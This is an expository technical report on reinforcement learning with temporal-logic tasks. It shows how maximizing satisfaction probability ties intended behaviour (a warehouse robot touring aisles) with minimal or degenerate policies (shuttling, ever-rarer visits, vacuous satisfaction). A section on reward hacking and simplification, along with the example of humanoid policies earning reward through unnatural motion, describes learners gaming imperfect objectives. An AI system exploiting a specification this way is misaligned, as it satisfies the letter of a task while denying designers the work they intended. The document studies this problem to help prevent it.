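# Why maximizing the probability of satisfying a temporal-logic task does not separate minimal from intended behaviour

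## Temporal-logic tasks and the probability of satisfying them

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about events over time, such as that something will eventually happen, never happen, or keep happening. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying programs, and engineers now also use it to set tasks for systems that learn. In reinforcement learning, a program (the learner) learns by trial and error which actions to take. A designer can write the task as an LTL formula and train the learner to maximize the satisfaction probability, the chance that a run of its behaviour makes the formula true.

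This objective scores a behaviour only by its probability of satisfying the formula. Two behaviours with the same probability get the same score, even if one does what the designer intended and the other does the least the formula allows. Which one the learner ends up with then depends on things outside the formula, such as the learning algorithm or how delayed rewards are discounted.

### Environments and policies

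The standard model of a learner's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. For temporal-logic tasks, the model also needs labels that mark which facts hold in each state. A run is the infinite sequence of states the learner visits if it acts forever.

As an example, a robot in a small warehouse starts at a control panel, cell c, the only cell labelled "check". Next to c is a dock, d, whose only exit leads back to c. A ring of nine aisle cells, a1 to a9, leads from c back to c, and the robot can travel it in either direction. The MDP has 11 states, one for each cell. At each step the robot must move to a neighbouring cell, and every move succeeds.

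A policy is a rule that gives the learner's action, or a probability distribution over actions. The simplest policies depend only on the current state. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses the most general definition, in which the action may depend on the whole history of the run. Such a policy can count, alternate between actions, or change its behaviour over time. Finite-memory policies lie in between. They have a fixed number of memory states and move between them during the run.

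### Why designers turned from rewards to formulas

Reinforcement learning usually works with a reward function, which gives the learner a numerical reward at each step. The learner maximizes its expected discounted return, the sum of all rewards, each multiplied by γ^t, where t is the step and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Writing a reward function by hand that produces the right behaviour is hard, and Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) call the work "tedious and error-prone" in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*.

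*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which a learner must reach a goal without touching a bad state. Option A passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal, so it always fails the task. Option B reaches the goal without touching a bad state with probability 1 − p, but with probability p it enters a bad state and stays there forever. Option B is so the right choice for every p below 1.

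Now suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 at the goal, subtracts a penalty r for each step in a bad state, and sets γ to 0.8. Getting stuck in a bad state forever gives a total penalty of r + 0.8r + 0.64r + … = 5r, while the single touch in option A gives only r. Option B therefore has the higher return only if r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p. When p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 is enough. When p is 0.3, the left side is negative for every positive r, so no penalty makes option B optimal. The reward adds up visits to bad states, whereas the task depends only on whether there were any. An LTL formula for "no bad state until the goal" has a satisfaction probability of 0 under option A and 1 − p under option B, so it correctly ranks B above A for every p below 1.

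More elaborate rewards can also be earned by unnatural behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write reward code and revise it after seeing the trained policy. On two benchmark tasks for a simulated humanoid, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies earned a comparable reward, one by hopping while facing backward and the other by rocking in place. The human study was small, with two of the paper's authors as raters, but 70 of the 73 humanoid ratings gave the lowest possible score for naturalness.

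Temporal-logic formulas have an exact meaning, and software can translate them into a reward signal automatically. In *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022) add that a single reward number blurs the difference between what a task requires and what is merely desirable, while a formula can state the requirement separately. In *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*, Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026) write that linear temporal logic (LTL) is appealing because it can specify what a system should do "without prescribing how". This also allows the system to do the task in ways the designer never wanted.

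### Four formulas

LTL builds formulas from labels, using the ordinary connectives (not, and, or, if–then) and a few temporal operators. *LeanLTL* (2025) gives short readings of these operators. X p ("next") is true if p holds at the next step. p U q ("until") is true if q eventually holds and p holds at least until then. F p ("eventually") is true if p holds now or at some later step, and G p ("always") is true if p holds now and at every later step.

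Four short formulas cover most of the patterns that matter for comparing minimal and intended behaviour:

- F a, "eventually a". One occurrence of a, at any time, makes this true, and nothing that happens afterwards can change it.
- G not-b, "never b". One occurrence of b makes this false for good. No finite stretch of clean behaviour makes it true for good, since b could still occur later.
- GF p, "p again and again, forever". At every step of the run, p holds now or still lies ahead, which means that p holds infinitely often. No finite stretch settles this formula either way. A robot that has stayed away from the panel for a year may yet return, and one that has visited it a million times may stop.
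- G(request → F grant), "every request eventually gets a grant". The grant must come at the same step as the request or later, and there is no deadline.

LTLf is a variant of the logic interpreted over finite runs. In it, F a requires a to occur before the run is over, and "next" needs a convention for the last step, where no next step exists. The change matters most for GF p, which is true on a finite run exactly when p holds at the last step, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*.

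### From formula to automaton to product

A learner acts one step at a time, so it needs to track its progress on a formula at each step. It can do this with an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels of the run in order and changes state as it reads. Most of this work uses Büchi automata, in which some states are accepting. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite run if the run takes it through an accepting state infinitely often.

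The automaton for GF check needs two states. It enters the accepting state whenever the robot's new cell has the label "check" and the other state whenever the cell lacks that label. The automaton for F a has a waiting state and an accepting state. The first a moves it to the accepting state, where it loops forever, so it visits that state infinitely often whatever the learner does next. Jackermeier and Abate (2024) note in *DeepLTL* that tasks of this type, which a learner can complete in finite time, always end in such a one-state loop. The automaton for G not-b starts in its accepting state, leaves it at the first b and cannot return. The automaton for G(request → F grant) is in its accepting state when no request is pending.

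No deterministic Büchi automaton, in which the current state and label determine the next state, can represent the formula FG a ("from some point on, a forever"). Hahn and colleagues therefore use limit-deterministic automata, which may make one guess, here that the permanent stretch of a has begun, and then proceed without further choices. The earlier *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) used Rabin automata, whose acceptance rule also includes states that the run may visit only finitely often. With either type, the size of the automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula in the worst case.

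The next step pairs the automaton with the environment. In the product MDP, each state is a pair (s, q) of an environment state s and an automaton state q. If P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′ in the environment, then the product has

P((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if the automaton moves from q to q′ on reading the label of s′, and 0 otherwise.

A product state is accepting if its automaton half is accepting. An accepting cycle is a loop in the product that passes through an accepting state, so a learner that repeats the loop forever satisfies the formula. When moves have random outcomes, the counterpart of an accepting cycle is an accepting end component, a region where the learner can stay forever and keep returning to an accepting state.

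The pairing gives the learner the memory that the task requires. In an example from Voloshin and colleagues, a robot must walk between an office and a coffee room forever. When it is in the corridor, the way it should go depends on the room it visited last, which the automaton state records. As a result, a policy that depends only on the current product state corresponds to a finite-memory policy in the original environment, and *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) states that the best such policy achieves the highest possible satisfaction probability. In practice nobody has to construct the whole product, because the software just updates q from the labels at each step, as Jackermeier and Abate explain.

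In the warehouse, the product has 22 pairs of cell and automaton state, but only 11 can occur, because the automaton is in its accepting state exactly when the robot is at c. The robot needs no extra memory to satisfy GF check.

### Satisfaction probability

Let φ be a formula and π a policy, and let τ be a random run that π produces. The satisfaction probability is

Pr(π ⊨ φ) = E[ 1(τ ⊨ φ) ],

where τ ⊨ φ means that the run makes the formula true, the indicator 1(·) equals 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and E is the average over runs. In the product MDP, the same number is the probability that the run visits accepting states infinitely often. The objective is Boolean: each run contributes either 1 or 0.

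The frequency of the visits therefore has no effect on the score. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to pass an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a 0.5 probability of failing altogether and otherwise passes one at every step. The first has a satisfaction probability of 1 and the second 0.5, although the second passes five times as many accepting transitions on average. Researchers accordingly treat satisfaction probability as an objective in its own right. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026), for instance, lists it separately from expected discounted return.

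Because a task is judged over an infinite run, tiny differences in the environment can greatly change the probability of satisfying it. Littman and colleagues consider a learner that must stay in a good state forever and has two actions to choose from. If one action keeps it there with probability exactly 1 at each step, always choosing that action satisfies the task with probability 1. If that per-step probability is 0.999999, the learner will eventually leave the state, and the satisfaction probability is 0. No finite number of trials can reliably tell the two cases apart.

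Formulas like GF check avoid this difficulty in environments where the learner can get from any state to any other. Nothing that happens in a finite period at the start of a run can violate these formulas, a property Kazemi and colleagues call absolute liveness. In such environments, the highest achievable probability of satisfying them is either 0 or 1. The warehouse is such an environment, and its highest probability is 1.

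Since 2018, learners have been able to pursue this objective without first estimating the environment's transition probabilities. Hahn and colleagues, and separately Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2018), published methods that turn the acceptance condition into rewards and then apply standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

### Three policies for the warehouse robot

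The designer of the warehouse task wants the robot to tour the aisles and pass the panel on each round. Since the panel sits where the ring begins and ends, the designer writes GF check. Many policies satisfy this formula, and this report uses three of them throughout.

The shuttle moves from c to d and back repeatedly. Its accepting cycle has 2 steps, the shortest the map allows, and the robot never enters an aisle.

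The tour goes from c around the ring from a1 to a9 and back to c. Its accepting cycle has 10 steps, and it is the behaviour the designer intended.

On its nth trip, the fading visitor steps from c to a1, walks to a2 and back n times, and then returns to c. The trip takes 2n + 2 steps, so the gaps between visits are 4, 6, 8 and so on, growing without limit. After 100 trips the robot has taken 10,300 steps, and about 1% of them were arrivals at the panel, a share that keeps falling towards zero. The shuttle and the tour depend only on the current cell, but the fading visitor needs a counter that can grow forever, so it is a policy only under the general definition that allows dependence on the whole history.

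*Infinite-state games with finitary conditions* (2013) describes this kind of behaviour in a game on an infinite graph, where a player cannot avoid visiting accepting positions infinitely often but can make the stretches between visits longer in every round. *Finitary languages* (2011) defines a stricter acceptance rule that excludes such runs because it requires waiting times to stay bounded in the long run. The shuttle, with a gap of 2, and the tour, with a gap of 10, satisfy the stricter rule, but the fading visitor does not. Ordinary Büchi acceptance, and therefore GF check, requires no such bound.

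All three policies therefore satisfy GF check with probability 1. Every gap in the fading visitor's schedule is finite, so another visit always follows, and the other two policies return on a fixed schedule. Their scores are equal because the score depends only on whether a run satisfies the formula. A designer who measures a satisfaction probability of 1 for the trained robot cannot tell from this whether the robot has ever completed a round of the aisles.

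## What it means for an objective to be indifferent

An objective is indifferent between two policies if it gives them the same score. Satisfaction probability creates such ties in two steps.

The first step sorts runs into two classes, those that satisfy the specification and those that don't. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) treat a specification as just a set of "desirable" sequences of labels. All successes therefore count the same, and so do all failures. Under G not-b, a run with a single b after a million steps without one counts as 0, and so does a run with b at every step.

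The second step averages over runs, which leaves one number per policy. The objective ranks two policies equally if they have the same number, even if they succeed in different runs. Suppose a robot's battery is faulty in 10% of runs and its floor is wet in another 10%. A policy that fails exactly when the battery is faulty and a policy that fails exactly when the floor is wet both score 0.9.

For some formulas, the first step discards almost the whole run. *DARSY* (2026) presents a tool for computing policies when the system's dynamics are unknown. It uses a fragment of LTL in which every satisfying run has a good prefix, a finite opening stretch that guarantees satisfaction however the run continues. F a belongs to this fragment, so after the first a the robot can stop, wander off or undo its work without affecting the score. GF check lies outside the fragment because no finite prefix determines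 whether the formula holds.

### The optimal set

Let p*(φ) be the highest satisfaction probability that any policy can achieve for the formula φ. The optimal set contains every policy that reaches it:

Opt(φ) = { π : Pr(π ⊨ φ) = p*(φ) }.

Alur and colleagues define this set for specifications of any kind, and Voloshin and colleagues define it for LTL formulas. The usual learning problem is to find only one member of the set. For example, *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* states the goal as finding "an optimal finite-memory policy", so any member with finite memory is a correct answer.

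The optimal set also depends on which policies the designer allows. For GF check, it includes the fading visitor only when policies may depend on the whole history.

In the warehouse, the set is large even if we count only deterministic policies that depend only on the current cell. There are 3 possible moves at c, 1 at d and 2 at each of the nine aisle cells, which gives 3 × 2⁹ = 1,536 such policies. Of these, 1,026 satisfy GF check with probability 1. Under the other 510, the robot eventually moves back and forth between two aisle cells forever. Many of the 1,026 differ only in the moves they choose at cells the robot never reaches, so together they produce only five distinct behaviours. The robot can shuttle between c and d, step into a1 or a9 and straight back out, or tour the ring in either direction.

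Many randomized policies are also optimal for GF check. For example, an untrained robot that moves to a random neighbouring cell at each step returns to the panel infinitely often with probability 1, because the map is finite and every cell is reachable from every other.

### The spread of the designer's utility

The designer is usually not indifferent, and a utility function can express what the designer wants beyond the formula. The largest possible loss from the objective's indifference is then the highest value of this utility in the optimal set minus the lowest.

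Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, study the same quantity in a different setting. A leader places extra rewards in an environment, and a follower then maximizes its own total reward. When several policies are equally good for the follower, the leader's payoff can depend on which one the follower picks. The leader's best payoff among these policies is called the optimistic value, and the worst is called the pessimistic value. In one example, the follower can walk to a goal worth 3 or a goal worth 2, and the leader can place up to 1 unit of reward on the way to the goal worth 2. The leader earns 1 if the follower reaches that reward. If the leader places the full unit, both routes are worth 3 to the follower, so the optimistic value is 1 and the pessimistic value is 0. If the leader places any less, the follower takes the route to the goal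 worth 3, and the leader gets nothing.

In the warehouse, suppose the designer's utility is the long-run number of aisles the robot inspects per 100 steps. Each of the nine aisle cells counts as one aisle, and counts at most once between consecutive arrivals at the panel, so pacing back and forth adds nothing to the count. The tour inspects 9 aisles in 10 steps, or 90 per 100. The policies below all satisfy GF check with probability 1.

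| Policy | Aisles inspected per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Tour | 90 |
| Fair coin toss at the panel between a tour and a shuttle trip | 75 |
| Step into a1 and straight back | 50 |
| Every move at random | about 26 |
| Fading visitor | 0 (in the limit) |
| Shuttle | 0 |

No satisfying policy scores above 90, because a trip that returns the way it came inspects at most one aisle per two steps, and a full round inspects nine aisles in at least ten steps. The spread is therefore 90 − 0 = 90, which is the whole range of the utility. Varying the coin's bias from always shuttling to always touring gives every value in between.

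The random robot inspects about 26 aisles per 100 steps, and the shuttle inspects none. If a learner starts by moving at random and settles on the shuttle, training has made the robot less useful, even though its satisfaction probability was 1 both before and after training.

The spread depends on the utility, so the formula alone does not determine it. *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2009) compares three controllers for a formula that requires a grant at the same step as each request or at the next one. One controller grants all the time, another grants exactly when a request arrives, and the last delays its grant by a step when it can. The paper scores each controller by its long-run average reward on the worst possible sequence of requests. If every step without a grant earns 1, the scores are 0, 0 and 1/2. If every step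 earns 1 except those with an unnecessary grant, the scores are 0, 1 and 1. Both measures are reasonable, but the prompt controller scores higher than the one that grants constantly only under the second.

Ties are harmless when the designer values all the tied policies equally. In another grid from Wu and colleagues, each route has a twin that passes through the same rewarded cells, so no placement of rewards can leave the follower with a single best route. The twins are also worth the same to the leader, so it does not matter which one the follower takes. Likewise, a designer who wanted only regular arrivals at the panel, and did not care how the robot spent the time in between, would lose nothing if the robot shuttled.

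### Stronger and weaker formulas

A designer who finds the robot shuttling might add a clause. If the middle aisle cell, a5, is labelled "far", the formula GF check ∧ GF far requires the robot to visit both the panel and the middle of the ring infinitely often. The tour satisfies this formula, but the shuttle does not. Bacchiani (2026) proves a theorem about such pairs in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*.

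If every run that satisfies φ_strong also satisfies φ_weak, and some policy satisfies φ_strong with probability 1, then that policy maximizes the probability of satisfying each formula.

Proof. Let π satisfy φ_strong with probability 1. Every run that satisfies φ_strong also satisfies φ_weak, so Pr(π ⊨ φ_weak) ≥ Pr(π ⊨ φ_strong) = 1. No probability exceeds 1, so π maximizes the probability of satisfying each formula.

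Bacchiani states the theorem for finite runs, with a reward at the end of each run that satisfies the formula. The proof uses only the implication from φ_strong to φ_weak and the fact that no probability exceeds 1, so it also holds for infinite runs. It applies to every policy that satisfies φ_strong with probability 1, so Opt(φ_strong) is a subset of Opt(φ_weak). Dropping the "far" clause therefore adds the shuttle to the optimal set without removing the tour. Both satisfy the weaker formula with probability 1, so the tour's extra work cannot raise its score.

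The theorem limits what we can learn about a clause's influence on training by weakening the clause, retraining and comparing the two policies. Bacchiani points out that the two objectives can share perfect optima, so the policies may differ only because of how the learner broke the tie. He does not conclude that clauses never influence training, and he detected an influence when he compared two objectives that do not imply one another.

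The condition that some policy reaches probability 1 is essential. Suppose that each move into an aisle cell carries a 1 in 10,000 risk that the robot jams there for good. A robot that keeps entering the aisles will eventually jam, so every policy has probability 0 of satisfying GF check ∧ GF far, and every policy, including the tour, is optimal for that formula. For GF check alone, the shuttle still has probability 1, but the tour's probability falls from 1 to 0.

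### Shaping the reward does not break the tie

Learning is slow when the reward arrives only at the end of a run, so designers often add intermediate rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. Bacchiani's Lemma 1 shows that a common form of shaping does not separate the tour from the shuttle.

The method assigns a number Φ(t, s), the potential, to each time t and state s, where the state includes progress on the formula. At each step the learner receives an extra reward equal to the change in potential, Φ(t+1, s_{t+1}) − Φ(t, s_t). Over a run of H steps these extra rewards add up to Φ(H, s_H) − Φ(0, s_0), because the intermediate terms cancel. The starting term does not depend on the policy. Bacchiani sets the final potential to a for every run that satisfies the formula and to a lower value, b, for every run that does not.

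Let R be the reward at the end of a satisfying run and P the policy's satisfaction probability. The expected return is then

R·P + a·P + b·(1 − P) − E[Φ(0, s_0)] = c + k·P,

where k = R + a − b and c = b − E[Φ(0, s_0)]. Since k is positive, the return rises with P and depends on nothing else about the policy. If R is 1, a is 0, b is −1 and the starting potential is −0.8, the return is 2P − 0.2. Every policy that always satisfies the formula gets 1.8, whatever route it takes.

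The result depends on the final potential having only two values. If the final potential differed between satisfying runs, for instance because it also measured the distance to some place on the map, the shaped reward would rank those runs. Bacchiani therefore limits the lemma to shaping with a two-valued final potential.

Translating a formula into rewards can also change the set of optimal policies. Alur and colleagues require only that every policy that is optimal for the rewards is also optimal for the formula, so a valid translation can leave out some of the formula's optimal policies. The rewards may then make only the shuttle or only the tour optimal, even though both are optimal for the formula.

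### Wrong formulas

Indifference differs from an ordinary mistake in the formula, which leaves the intended behaviour out of the optimal set. If the dock had the label "dock" and the designer wrote GF dock by mistake, the tour would have a satisfaction probability of 0 and the shuttle 1. The designer can find such a mistake by comparing the satisfaction probability of the intended behaviour with the maximum. For GF check the two are equal, so the comparison does not reveal a problem.

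Whether a formula is wrong or indifferent can depend on the environment. GF check is indifferent in the original warehouse, but it excludes the tour in the warehouse with jams. A designer who could free a jammed robot by hand might still want the tour.

### Vacuous satisfaction

In model checking, software tests whether every run of a system satisfies a formula. A system can pass for an uninteresting reason. For example, G(request → F grant), which says that every request is eventually followed by a grant, holds in any system that never produces a request, even if the system cannot grant one.

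*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the classical definition of vacuity, which comes from Beer and colleagues. A formula φ is vacuous in one of its parts, ψ, for a given system if replacing ψ with any other formula does not change whether the system satisfies φ. If ψ occurs only once, a single replacement is enough to check this. In the example, replacing F grant with "false" gives G(request → false), which means that no request ever occurs. If the system satisfies this too, F grant had no effect on the original result.

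The IBM group found that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. Kupferman and Vardi (2003), in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, strengthened the definition by checking whether every part of a formula affects its truth. They also showed how to generate "interesting witnesses", which are runs that satisfy the formula non-vacuously. Later work changed the definition again because adding an irrelevant label to the model can change the result of the replacement test, and because the test works poorly for parts that occur more than once.

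Bacchiani adapts the idea to learned policies, whose runs vary. He replaces a part ψ of the formula with whichever constant, true or false, makes the formula harder to satisfy. The vacuity score of a policy is the share of its satisfying runs that also satisfy this harder formula. A score of 1 means that ψ mattered in none of the successful runs, and 0 means that it mattered in all of them. The score is undefined for a policy that never satisfies the formula.

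His running example is a grid in which the learner must reach a goal, avoid holes and, if it ever enters a cell labelled "act", later visit a cell labelled "reset". Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One goes through "act" and then "reset", and the other avoids "act". Both have the same return and a satisfaction probability of 1, so satisfaction probability is indifferent between them. The vacuity score for "reset" differs, at 0 on the path through "act" and 1 on the other.

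The warehouse shows that indifference can also occur without vacuity. Replacing "check" with "false" in GF check gives a formula that no run can satisfy, so the label matters in every successful run, and the shuttle's vacuity score is 0. A designer who relied on vacuity checks would find nothing wrong with the shuttle. Vacuous satisfaction can be desirable, too. For example, a designer who requires the robot to report every spill probably hopes there will be no spills.

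### Reward hacking and simplification

Reward hacking means that optimizing an imperfect measure of success, a proxy, leads to poor results by the true measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give it a formal definition. Let J₁ be a policy's value under the true reward and J₂ its value under the proxy. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

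J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Reward hacking in this sense requires the proxy to reverse a strict preference, and turning one into a tie does not count. All members of an optimal set have the same satisfaction probability, so choosing between them can never be reward hacking, however much the designer loses.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy J₂ a simplification of J₁ if it never reverses a strict preference, ties every pair of policies that J₁ ties, and also ties at least one pair that J₁ ranks. The simplification is trivial if J₂ ties all the policies. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the true values of cleaning them are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts clean rooms is a simplification. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy reverses a preference, because cleaning only the kitchen is better than cleaning the other two rooms (3 against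 2.5) but gets a lower proxy score (1 against 2).

In the original warehouse, without jams, GF check is a nontrivial simplification of the designer's utility over policies that depend only on the current cell, including randomized ones. This assumes that a run in which the robot stops returning to the panel is worth −10. Each of these policies either keeps bringing the robot back to the panel with probability 1 or eventually strands it with probability 1. The first kind satisfies the task and has utilities between 0 and 90, while the second has utility −10. GF check therefore reverses no preference and gives equally useful policies equal scores, but it also gives the tour and the shuttle the same score. The simplification is nontrivial because both 0 and 1 occur as scores.

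The answer changes once policies have memory. Skalse and colleagues' argument about mixed policies carries over to this case. The tour is the best policy by both measures, and a stranding policy is the worst by both. Suppose the robot tosses a weighted coin once at the start, then follows the tour forever with probability λ and the stranding policy otherwise. This mixture has satisfaction probability λ and expected utility 90λ − 10(1 − λ). The shuttle has utility 0 and satisfaction probability 1, so the mixture matches its utility at λ = 0.1 and its satisfaction probability at λ = 1. For any λ in between, the mixture has a higher utility than the shuttle but a lower satisfaction probability. At λ = 0.55, for example, its utility is 45 and its satisfaction probability is 0.55. GF check and the designer's utility are therefore hackable as a pair.

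More generally, if policies can mix in this way, a proxy that is neither constant nor hackable must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues prove the same for policies that depend only on the current state, but their proof applies to discounted rewards, whose values change smoothly as the policy changes. The satisfaction probability of GF check jumps between 0 and 1, so it can be a simplification on state-based policies in the warehouse.

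The reversal also occurs among near-optimal policies. With λ = 0.99, the mixture has a utility of 89 and a satisfaction probability of 0.99, and maximizing satisfaction probability still selects the shuttle over it. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as strict and stress that a learner will not necessarily hack a hackable proxy. Still, the example suggests that small differences in failure rates can easily break exact ties. In a real warehouse, a ten-step round through the aisles would probably fail slightly more often than a two-step shuttle, and GF check would then rank the shuttle strictly higher.

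## The least demanding ways to satisfy a formula

To satisfy a formula, a policy has to bring the learner into a region of the product MDP where it can keep satisfying the formula forever, and then do enough there to satisfy it. The satisfaction probability does not depend on how long the learner takes to reach the region, and the formula often requires very little of it after that.

### Accepting end components

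These regions are end components. An end component is a set of states together with some of the actions available in them. None of these actions can lead out of the set, and the learner can get from any state in the set to any other using only these actions. An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it. Voloshin and colleagues call a maximal end component accepting if it contains an accepting state.

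The limit on actions matters when moves have random outcomes. In one diagram, an action available from a state in an accepting component has some chance of sending the robot into a region with no accepting state and no exit. The component includes that state but not the action. A robot that kept taking the action would eventually get stuck in that region.

Maximizing satisfaction probability then becomes a problem of reaching some accepting component with the highest possible probability. Once inside, the learner can stay there and return to an accepting state infinitely often with probability 1, because it can always get back to that state. Voloshin and colleagues point out that choosing uniformly at random among the component's actions is enough.

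Every state in an accepting component therefore has a maximum satisfaction probability of 1. *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) states the general rule that all states of an end component have the same maximum probability of reaching a given target, since the learner can move between them at will. Inside an accepting component, a policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 whether it visits accepting states often, rarely or after long detours, as long as the visits never stop.

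In the warehouse, all 11 product states form one accepting end component, which contains several smaller end components. The shuttle uses one of the smallest accepting ones, made up of c and d. Two neighbouring aisle cells also form an end component, but it has no accepting state. A robot that moves between these two cells forever therefore fails the task, even though it never leaves the large accepting component.

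### What each type of formula allows

For F a, nothing that happens after the first a affects whether the formula is satisfied. In the product, the first a takes the learner into a full copy of the environment in which every state is accepting. Suppose a delivery robot has the task F delivered, where "delivered" holds whenever the parcel lies on the customer's doorstep. The robot can put the parcel down, pick it up again at the next step and drive away with it. It can also drive around for a year before delivering the parcel. Both behaviours have a satisfaction probability of 1.

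For GF p, the least demanding behaviour is to repeat the shortest loop through an accepting state, and the environment determines which loops exist. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) describes a patrol that must visit a red, a yellow and a green region forever while avoiding a blue one. One accepting cycle of the automaton goes through the regions one at a time. A shorter one requires the robot to be in yellow and green at the same step, which is impossible on the paper's map. If the two regions overlapped, the robot could stand in the overlap and take the shorter cycle while still satisfying the same formula.

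The learner can also make its visits rarer and rarer, like the fading visitor in the warehouse. Kazemi and colleagues show how far this can go in an environment where one state has the label a and another gives a reward of 1 per step. A policy that stays in the rewarding state for k steps, visits a, and repeats with a larger k each time satisfies GF a with certainty. Despite the visits to a, its long-run average reward is 1, the most that any policy can get.

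This policy also needs unlimited memory. Any finite-memory policy that satisfies GF a with probability 1 visits a with some positive long-run frequency f, so its average reward is at most 1 − f. The average can still come as close to 1 as the designer allows, because the formula sets no minimum above zero for f. If k is fixed, the average reward is k/(k + 2), so k = 198 gives 0.99.

Randomness can replace the memory. In a component that Voloshin and colleagues describe, a robot can go back and forth between two states at a cost of 4 per step, or take a three-step loop through the accepting state at costs of 4, 7 and 7. Going back and forth forever has the lowest average cost, but it never visits the accepting state. If the robot chooses the longer loop with probability η each time, it satisfies the task with probability 1 for every η above 0, at an average cost of (8 + 10η)/(2 + η) per step.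 At η = 0.01 the average is about 4.03. Halving η always lowers it, so no policy of this kind has the lowest cost.

A learner can satisfy FG p by reaching one state where p holds and staying there. Suppose a designer wants a security robot to settle into patrolling a building and writes FG inside. The robot can drive into the entrance hall and stand there. This behaviour uses the smallest possible end component, a single state with one action that leads back to it. The robot may also take any finite amount of time to settle, and leave the building any finite number of times first.

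Whereas a run can satisfy GF p even if p is almost never true, it can violate FG inside even if the robot is inside almost all the time. Suppose the robot repeatedly leaves for one step, and each stay inside is one step longer than the last. The share of time it spends inside approaches 100%, but it violates FG inside because it never stops leaving. Kazemi and colleagues use a similar schedule to show that a policy can fail FG a and still earn the same average reward as one that satisfies it.

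A learner can satisfy "a or b" by doing whichever is easier. A designer who writes F cleaned ∨ F reported may want the robot to clean up a spill and to report it only if cleaning fails. But a robot that always reports and never cleans also satisfies the formula.

The easier branch is not always the shorter one, because the shorter one may be riskier. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a robot on a grid must end up in an a-cell or a b-cell for good and never enter a c-cell. The robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. From one corner, the shortest route to a safe cell carries a 0.2 probability of entering a c-cell. The learned policy takes another route that avoids the c-cells with probability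 1. Maximizing the probability of satisfaction therefore allows either a short, easy route or a longer, harder one only when both are equally likely to succeed.

When the task is only G not-b, the learner can satisfy it by doing nothing, provided it can stay in a safe state. In some environments, doing nothing scores strictly higher than the intended behaviour. In another example from Voloshin and colleagues, a computer has to send a packet to another computer by one of two routes. On the first, a hacker always reads the packet and passes it on, and on the second, a hacker steals it with probability p. The task "always safe" correctly favours the second route, which scores 1 − p, but only because the sender must use one of the two. If it could also keep the packet, doing so would score 1.

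A learner can satisfy a conditional vacuously by avoiding its condition. Bozkurt and colleagues describe a nursery robot that must keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, and must notify an adult if it wakes the baby. Apart from a ban on entering a danger zone, every clause of their formula is conditional. After charging, for example, the robot must go to the baby before it visits the adult. The robot starts at the charger, which triggers the chain of duties. If it started in an ordinary cell, any run that avoided the charger, the baby, the adult and the danger zone would satisfy the formula, even though the robot never checked on the baby.

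### When actions tie

All the minimal behaviours above satisfy their formulas, but a learner can also end up with a policy that fails, even if it has estimated every probability correctly. This happens because most learners estimate a value for each action in each state instead of comparing whole policies. They then act greedily, choosing an action with the highest value.

Suppose a robot in state s has to reach a goal. It can either "wait", which leaves it in s, or "go", which takes it to the goal for certain. The value of an action is the highest probability of reaching the goal after taking that action once. Both actions have value 1, because a robot that waits can still go at the next step. A greedy policy may therefore choose either action. If it chooses "wait", it will do so every time, and the robot will never reach the goal.

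No single wait lowers the probability of reaching the goal. A robot that waits n times and then goes reaches the goal with probability 1, however large n is. So does a robot that waits with probability 0.99 at each step, although it takes 100 steps on average. Either robot would fail only by waiting forever, which has probability 0.

Ties between actions are therefore worse than ties between policies. A learner can follow either of two tied policies and get the same score. Each of two tied actions is the first move of some optimal policy, but a policy that keeps repeating one of them may not be optimal.

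The same problem arises inside accepting components. In the warehouse, every cell has value 1 for GF check, and so does every move. All 1,536 policies that choose one move per cell are therefore greedy, including the 510 that strand the robot between two aisle cells. A learner that broke these ties at random would get a failing policy about one time in three.

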